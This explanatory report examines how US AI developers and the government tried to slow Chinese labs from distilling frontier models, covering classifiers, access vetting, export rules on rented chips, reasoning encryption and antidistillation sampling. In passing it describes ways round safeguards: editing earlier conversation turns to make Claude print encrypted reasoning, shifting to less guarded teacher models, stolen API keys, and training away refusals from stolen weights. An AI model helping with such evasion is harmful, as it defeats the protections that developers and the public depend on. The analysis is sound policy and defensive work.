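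### Zhipu's attempt on Fable

According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills for GLM-5.3 because Fable's safeguards had spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

This is the only case in the September report that involves Fable or Mythos, and it is the best available evidence that withholding one skill can work. But Anthropic is the only source for it, and benefits from an account that makes its newest safeguards look most effective. Anthropic also does not say how much the answers from the other laboratory's model improved GLM-5.3, while Zhipu credits its own reinforcement learning.

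The safeguards led Zhipu to distill the unnamed laboratory's model instead of Fable. A developer needs only one teacher model that has the skill and will answer questions about it, so the least protected model with that skill determines how long the delay lasts. If the model Zhipu used was nearly as good at hacking as Fable, Anthropic's precautions achieved very little.

Anthropic also kept selling the older Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers to block hacking requests when Fable came out. Adding classifiers later would have done little to preserve the delay, because GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from 16 June, was already about as good at hacking.

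### Whole models, single skills and vetted customers

Withholding a whole model hurts legitimate users the most. It left outsiders with nothing to distil, but for 63 days people outside Project Glasswing could not use a Mythos-class model even for work unrelated to hacking. During early testing of Fable, the payments company Stripe reported using it to change a program of 50 million lines in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months.

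With Fable, Anthropic withheld only some capabilities. It expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the remaining sessions were effectively as good as with Mythos 5. But the restrictions heavily affect a few professions. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered most biology and chemistry questions instead of Fable, and security workers couldn't use the stronger model for much of their daily work.

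Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still gain nothing dangerous. After the Amazon report, it trained another classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but mistakenly flags ordinary programming requests more often. Some customers complained that Fable had become worse after its return, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

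Withholding a skill in this way protects less than withholding the model, because the model still has the skill. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% on the hacking test CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7%. Only the safeguards keep Opus customers from a skill that Anthropic had recently thought too dangerous for general sale. Copiers can still collect the model's ordinary reasoning and programming, which Anthropic says can improve a student model's hacking.

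OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra. It released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and, according to Axios, limited the full functions to a small group of testers. Because of the public version, others could start copying Astra's other abilities without a wait like the one for Fable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had made a stricter request in the summer, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

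The third method is to vet customers and give those who pass access to the models' full capabilities. By November 2026, security teams could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for advanced hacking functions on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and other models. Life scientists had a separate programme. This method doesn't affect most users, but applicants have to wait and prove what they do, which is harder for a volunteer who maintains free software than for a bank. Anthropic also keeps what Mythos customers send and receive for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which some companies' privacy rules may not allow.

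Vetting has to be reliable, because the price will not deter someone who wants to copy the model. Mythos 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens, so a data set as large as DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would cost $172,000.

### Allies and defenders

The June order treated a security engineer in Paris the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies and governments in allied countries lost both models without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight. The Washington think tank CEPA concluded that the order had hurt the people who defend networks, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the order had made no one safer.

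Most of this harm came from how the government acted. It gave no notice, published no criteria and at first exempted nobody, although Anthropic already had a list of vetted defenders in more than fifteen countries. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. An order that exempted those partners from the start would have delayed rivals just as much.

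A second article from CEPA argues that the order drove European and Asian customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off. That could cost American companies business, but it affects the delay only indirectly, by giving Chinese laboratories more money for their next models.

### Ways around the access rules

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers that inspectors can check. A hosted model does have a physical chokepoint, because every answer comes from servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, but it is difficult to identify who is using a model.

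Some Chinese companies can buy access legally. According to the Atlantic Council, the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but US export law does not restrict sales of AI services to their subsidiaries. Google allows such sales in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as the customer does not distil its models. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies outside China and Hong Kong, but in June it suspended Alibaba-affiliated customers on suspicion of distillation.

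The Atlantic Council compares these subsidiaries with the spyware trade, where the Israeli firm QuaDream used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers once export controls restricted it. It recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their ultimate owners, and that governments track the people behind restricted companies as well as the company names. Such rules would catch an openly owned subsidiary but would be less effective against MiniMax, which Anthropic says resells access to American models through a shell company with no visible link to itself.

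A copier or attacker can also steal an approved customer's identity. Anthropic describes criminals who stole API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model) from software companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If that key had belonged to a customer with full access to Mythos, the thieves might have had that access too, until somebody noticed.

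Anyone who stole the weights would bypass every rule on access. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos 5 without the classifiers, and could train away any remaining refusals. The size of the files offers little protection. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each is one terabyte, and the criminals in Anthropic's report stole more than that from a single technology company.

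AI developers presumably guard their weights much better than that company guarded its data. But a thief does not have to wait for a public release, so a successful theft could cut the delay almost to nothing. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so criminals and other countries would still have to wait.

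## Autumn 2026: distillation hindered and overseas chips restricted

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 making their models harder to distil. In November the US government also restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A week after that rule took effect, Reuters reported that two leading Chinese laboratories were behind schedule or expected to be.

By autumn 2026, it had become harder for a laboratory short of chips to make up for some of the shortage through distillation. It had also become harder for a laboratory that lost access to a teacher model to put more computing power into its own reinforcement learning instead.

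### Two late models

Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so when Reuters published its report on the 26th. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

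Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A Reuters source at Moonshot expected the usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then appear around the middle of 2027 instead of around January. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, according to the French version of the report on Boursorama. The source did not think computing capacity inside China could make up for the loss. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3.

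GLM-5.5 had therefore missed its date, while the delay to Kimi K4 was still a forecast and depended on a complete loss of access, which had not yet happened.

### The rule on rented chips

Since October 2023, US rules had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not specify whether this covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

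The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for such customers.

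The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, the measure that the export rules use for chips. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758\ \text{chips}$$

This agrees with TechCrunch's calculation of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips.

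All the restricted customers of a data centre appear to share this allowance, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would together exceed it. Splitting one training run between several sites does not avoid the limit, because the rule counts data centres that share a workload as one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the limit is low by past standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated exports of more than twice as much computing power as small orders that need no licence.

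The next table shows what a laboratory could do with 750 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, if it had a data centre's whole allowance to itself. The figures for existing models and campaigns are estimates from earlier sections. For a model the size of GLM-5.5, the table assumes 60 billion parameters in use per token and 30 trillion tokens of training text, both guesses.

| Task | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
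|---|---|---|
| Two passes through DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, for a model of R1's size | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2 hours |
| One pass through Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each | 5.4 × 10²² | 2 days |
| The same at 25,000 tokens each | 6.8 × 10²³ | 26 days |
| Training DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Pre-training a model the size of GLM-5.5 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| Training GPT-5 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |

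The limit therefore makes it impractical to pre-train a new flagship model on rented chips but leaves plenty of computing power for distillation. It also hardly restricts an attacker who wants to run a downloaded model, since even Kimi K3 fits on two servers.

In the week before Reuters' report, The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment. The B300, one of the Blackwell chips, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times. At that price the contract would have paid for about 21 million chip-hours, or 2,400 chips for a year. If each chip trains about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as the rule's limits for the H100 and B200 imply, they could deliver roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the speculative estimate for GPT-5. The contract's terms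 are unknown, but losing that much computing power could plausibly delay a flagship model by months.

### Exceptions, deadlines and legal doubts

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some of the chips that Moonshot and others rent may therefore have stayed available for the rest of 2026. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, but not language models.

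It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any recipient in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except American companies and their subsidiaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for a few approved entities. Suppliers reacted at once. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked its partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to Boursorama. The rental price of the B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A sudden loss of Chinese demand would lower prices, though the fall may have other causes.

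Moonshot stepped up its search for computing power in Europe. The rule applies there too, so a large European cluster would need a licence, although Moonshot could still rent smaller, unconnected ones. It also planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The source's forecast of twelve months between releases assumes these alternatives will be insufficient.

The rule's legal basis is disputed. Commerce used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The law firm WilmerHale therefore doubts whether the department can impose every part of the rule. Commerce argues that the 2023 wording already covered some of these arrangements, and it has invited companies that broke the earlier rule to report themselves. Data centres may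 therefore drop Chinese customers even where the law is unclear, to avoid penalties for past business.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the announcement from Commerce's export bureau (BIS, 2026). The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

The same rule that tightened controls on computing power also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Commerce had never enforced that control, which was the government's only general export control on them.

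### Keeping the reasoning from copiers

A single request from a copier can look like an ordinary programming question, so developers look for patterns across many accounts, such as similar requests at similar times or repeated attempts to make the model write out its reasoning. In February TechInformed reported that Anthropic had built classifiers to detect such patterns and had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had often abused.

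Commercial resellers make such patterns harder to detect. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

A developer can also withhold the most useful training material by hiding the model's reasoning or showing only a summary. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can't read it but sends it back with the next request, so Claude can continue where it stopped.

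Copiers got around the encryption by changing an earlier part of the conversation and sending it back with the encrypted reasoning, which could lead Claude to print the reasoning in readable form. To prevent this, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each piece of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and rejects the request if it doesn't. Developers can choose to have the reasoning dropped instead, and Claude then continues without it.

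On some models, Anthropic limited the reuse of reasoning to the account that produced it or a linked account, so copiers can't simply move their collection to a new account after a ban. Anthropic also restricted the transfer of reasoning from its advanced models to weaker ones, whose safeguards might be easier to get around.

| Model | Accounts that can no longer edit the conversation | Reasoning tied to the account |
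|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | all | yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | those created since 31 August 2026 | yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | those created since 31 August 2026 | not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. The exemption for older accounts presumably makes them more valuable to resellers, who could buy or steal them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data that copiers collected by 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the estimate refers to reasoning tokens. Besides protecting the reasoning, Anthropic had deployed a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Some bans came within two hours of a campaign's start,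 according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

The estimate comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and excludes any copying the company fails to detect, so the true reduction is smaller than estimated if copiers have become better at hiding. Anthropic also does not know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

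Even a 99% cut can leave a lot of data. Cutting Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges by 90% to 99% would have left between 1.5 and 15 million, about 2 to 19 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its six student models. Final answers and a coding agent's commands also remain visible, and the student models in *CoT-Proxy* learned from such actions alone.

But a laboratory building a flagship model may want far more data than DeepSeek used for its small distilled models in 2025, and it needs examples of the teacher model's newest skills. Moonshot's experience suggests the defences do hinder copying. Reuters' source said it had become increasingly difficult to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which had slowed Moonshot's work. Unlike Anthropic, the source had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic's defences.

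Defences against distillation also burden ordinary customers. Programs that shorten old parts of a conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools may need rewriting, and dropping the reasoning can make a task use many more tokens. Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that is a rate per request, a million legitimate requests could produce up to 1,000 wrongful blocks, and customers may have to pay for some of them. Anthropic has also lost income. It turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

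### Making answers less useful to a student

Developers can also change a model's output so that a student model learns less from the output. Just Security notes that Anthropic was developing such countermeasures. One published method is *antidistillation sampling*, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025.

A language model normally picks each token *a* with some probability *p*_T(*a*). Antidistillation sampling adjusts that probability according to how much the token would harm a student that trained on it:

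$$q(a) \propto p_T(a)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(a)}$$

Here Δ(*a*) estimates how much a small training step on token *a* would raise a student's error on a chosen task, and *λ* sets the strength of the adjustment. The developer does not have the rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a substitute. It slightly changes the substitute's weights in the direction that makes it worse at the task, then compares the token's probability before and after the change. If the token becomes more likely, training on it should make the student worse at the task.

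Suppose the teacher can choose between only two tokens, one of which harms the student. The table shows how often the adjusted teacher picks the harmful token. Strength is the difference in *λ*Δ between the two tokens.

| Original probability of the harmful token | At strength 0.5 | At strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |

Where the teacher gives several tokens nearly equal probability, even the weak setting often changes which one is chosen, and the answer may be just as good. But a token with a probability of 1% is often a mistake. The strong setting makes such mistakes about seven times as common, which would spoil many answers several thousand tokens long. A developer that wants to harm the student more therefore has to accept a worse product.

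The method's success also depends on how closely the substitute resembles the rival's student. Copiers can discard wrong answers, as DeepSeek did with R1's training data, or have another model rewrite the text, which might remove the harmful choices. The method is less useful when the reasoning is already hidden, because a short final answer leaves little room for such changes.

A developer could spare most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects, but Anthropic's experience in June shows why customers might object. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it made the model less effective for some work on competing AI models. The company said it would alter users' prompts or adjust the model itself without telling them (quoted in Willison, 2026), and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The measure was separate from its safeguards against distillation, which notified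 users.

After protests, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff," Fortune reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Secret limits are a particular problem for researchers, who cannot tell whether a poor result is due to the model's ability or the developer's interference.

### Switching to another teacher

Moonshot started collecting data from Google's and Meta's models when Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, according to Reuters' source. The latest Google and Meta models had become good enough to be worth distilling. Neither company immediately commented.

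Let *t*_j be the date on which copiers can first query a teacher *j* that has a given skill, counted in months from the skill's first appearance, and *k*_j the months they need to copy it. The delay by distillation is then

$$\text{delay} = \min_j\,(t_j + k_j)$$

Suppose Claude offers the skill from the start, a Google model offers it two months later, and rivals need two months to copy it from either. Rivals copy Claude, so the delay is two months. If Anthropic's defences make copying Claude take six months, rivals switch to the Google model and have the skill after four. The defences add two months to the delay, rather than the four they would add if Claude were the only model rivals could copy. If Google's defences become equally good, the delay rises to six months.

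A leading developer therefore gains more from good defences when its competitors are far behind in the relevant skill. If several companies sell models with the same skill, one company's defences achieve little, though they still reduce its revenue and inconvenience its customers. Anthropic has called on other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar protections.

Companies already share technical signs of distillation, such as suspicious accounts, but only informally. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that the standards agency NIST should lead a common framework with minimum defences and confidential channels for sharing information. According to the memo, smaller model providers and resellers would benefit most because they lack the expertise to build their own defences. Protecting these companies would also do the most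 to preserve the delay that chip export controls impose, provided that they offer access to strong models.

### Penalties for copying

The White House warned of industrial-scale distillation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 but was slow to impose penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy against distillation and had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List because of it. Exporters need a licence to send a company on this Commerce Department list anything covered by US export rules. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested that AI companies' own defences against distillation might make government action less urgent.

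IAPS thinks private defences are not enough. Copiers who knowingly break a developer's terms lose little when they are caught, because they can open new accounts. Resellers profit from the traffic and have no reason to stop it. IAPS therefore recommends that the government consider Entity List designations for the copying laboratories and sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets. That law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties, and it may be broad enough to cover the resellers too.

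Just Security's article also favours the Entity List but would not start with the 2022 law, because it is unclear whether answers collected from a model count as trade secrets. It proposes three stages:

1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List.
2. The president bans American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and sanctions the people and resellers behind the campaigns.
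3. If the copying continues, the government freezes the laboratories' assets and threatens foreign cloud companies that serve them.

At each stage, the government would state what the laboratories had to do for it to ease the pressure.

Zhipu's record suggests that a listing alone achieves little. The US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu later distilled Claude, according to Anthropic, and published strong open-weight models. The listing was not tied to distillation, so stopping distillation would not have got Zhipu removed from the list. But a listing works mainly by denying a company chips and other goods, and distillation needs few chips. Penalties on the resellers would affect distillation more directly, at least until new resellers replaced them.

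Sanctions could also lead China to retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States can't easily replace, and they would hurt companies in other countries that have built products on Chinese models.

A broader objection is that distillation is common and often legitimate. Alibaba, for example, also uses it on its own models. American developers themselves trained on internet text, often without its authors' permission, which makes their complaints about copying look inconsistent. A law would have to distinguish fraudulent mass collection from a researcher's few thousand examples, and theft from a customer's ordinary use. If it relied on developers' terms of service for this, the leading companies could decide who may compete with them.

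Such a definition can be broad. Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, as well as models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply similar limits to the whole federal government and to software built on Chinese models. Neither measure was law in mid-October, and neither would lengthen the delay, because both concern only what American agencies buy.

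### How much of the slowdown the measures explain

Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and only one person linked GLM-5.5's delay to the safeguards. That person may know the project well but may also prefer to blame something outside the company. Zhipu did not immediately comment. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's improvement came from its own design changes, not from distillation. If so, better defences against distillation should have slowed Moonshot less than the source suggests.

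The chip rule can't have contributed much to GLM-5.5 missing its November date, because Commerce announced it on the 15th and it took effect only on the 19th, although some suppliers may have expected it and become more cautious earlier. Distillation safeguards had more time to have an effect. The model's size is another possible cause. At about 3 trillion parameters, GLM-5.5 is four times as large as Zhipu's previous models, and a first training run at a new scale often takes longer than planned.

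Both laboratories also kept releasing smaller updates. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu's users may have lost little capability because of the delay to GLM-5.5. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and released GLM-5.4 101 days after that announcement, but two intervals are too few to show a trend.

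For a fixed capability, a longer wait between releases adds less delay than the change in schedule suggests. Suppose that a laboratory's new models match what the frontier could do *L* months earlier, and that *n* equally good laboratories each publish a model every *I* months, evenly spaced. A new skill then reaches open weights after an average of

$$L + \frac{I}{2n}$$

months, because it has to wait for the next release. If Moonshot were the only such laboratory, going from six months between releases to twelve would add three months on average and six at most. With three laboratories, it would add one month on average even if all of them slowed down equally. The delay grows by more if less computing power and poorer training data also make each new model weaker, which increases *L*.

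The two measures should work better together than separately. Suppose a laboratory needs eight months to develop a skill alone and five to distil it, and the chip rule adds four months to developing it alone while the safeguards add four months to distilling it.

| Measures in force | Developing alone | Distilling | Delay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 8 months | 5 months | 5 months | |
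| chip rule only | 12 months | 5 months | 5 months | none |
| safeguards only | 8 months | 9 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| both | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months | 4 months |

In this example, the chip rule adds no delay while distillation remains easy. Once the safeguards are in place, the rule adds a month, because the laboratory can no longer fall back on developing the skill alone in eight months. The real effect may be larger, since a laboratory that can't distill from another model has to replace that model's examples with its own trial and error, which takes far more computing power.

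The figures in this example are invented, and a few weeks of evidence is not enough to estimate real ones. The next releases will provide more evidence. If Moonshot publishes Kimi K4 around January 2027, the combined measures will have caused little delay. A release in mid-2027 would fit the source's forecast, especially if Moonshot's suppliers had failed to get licences by 17 February.
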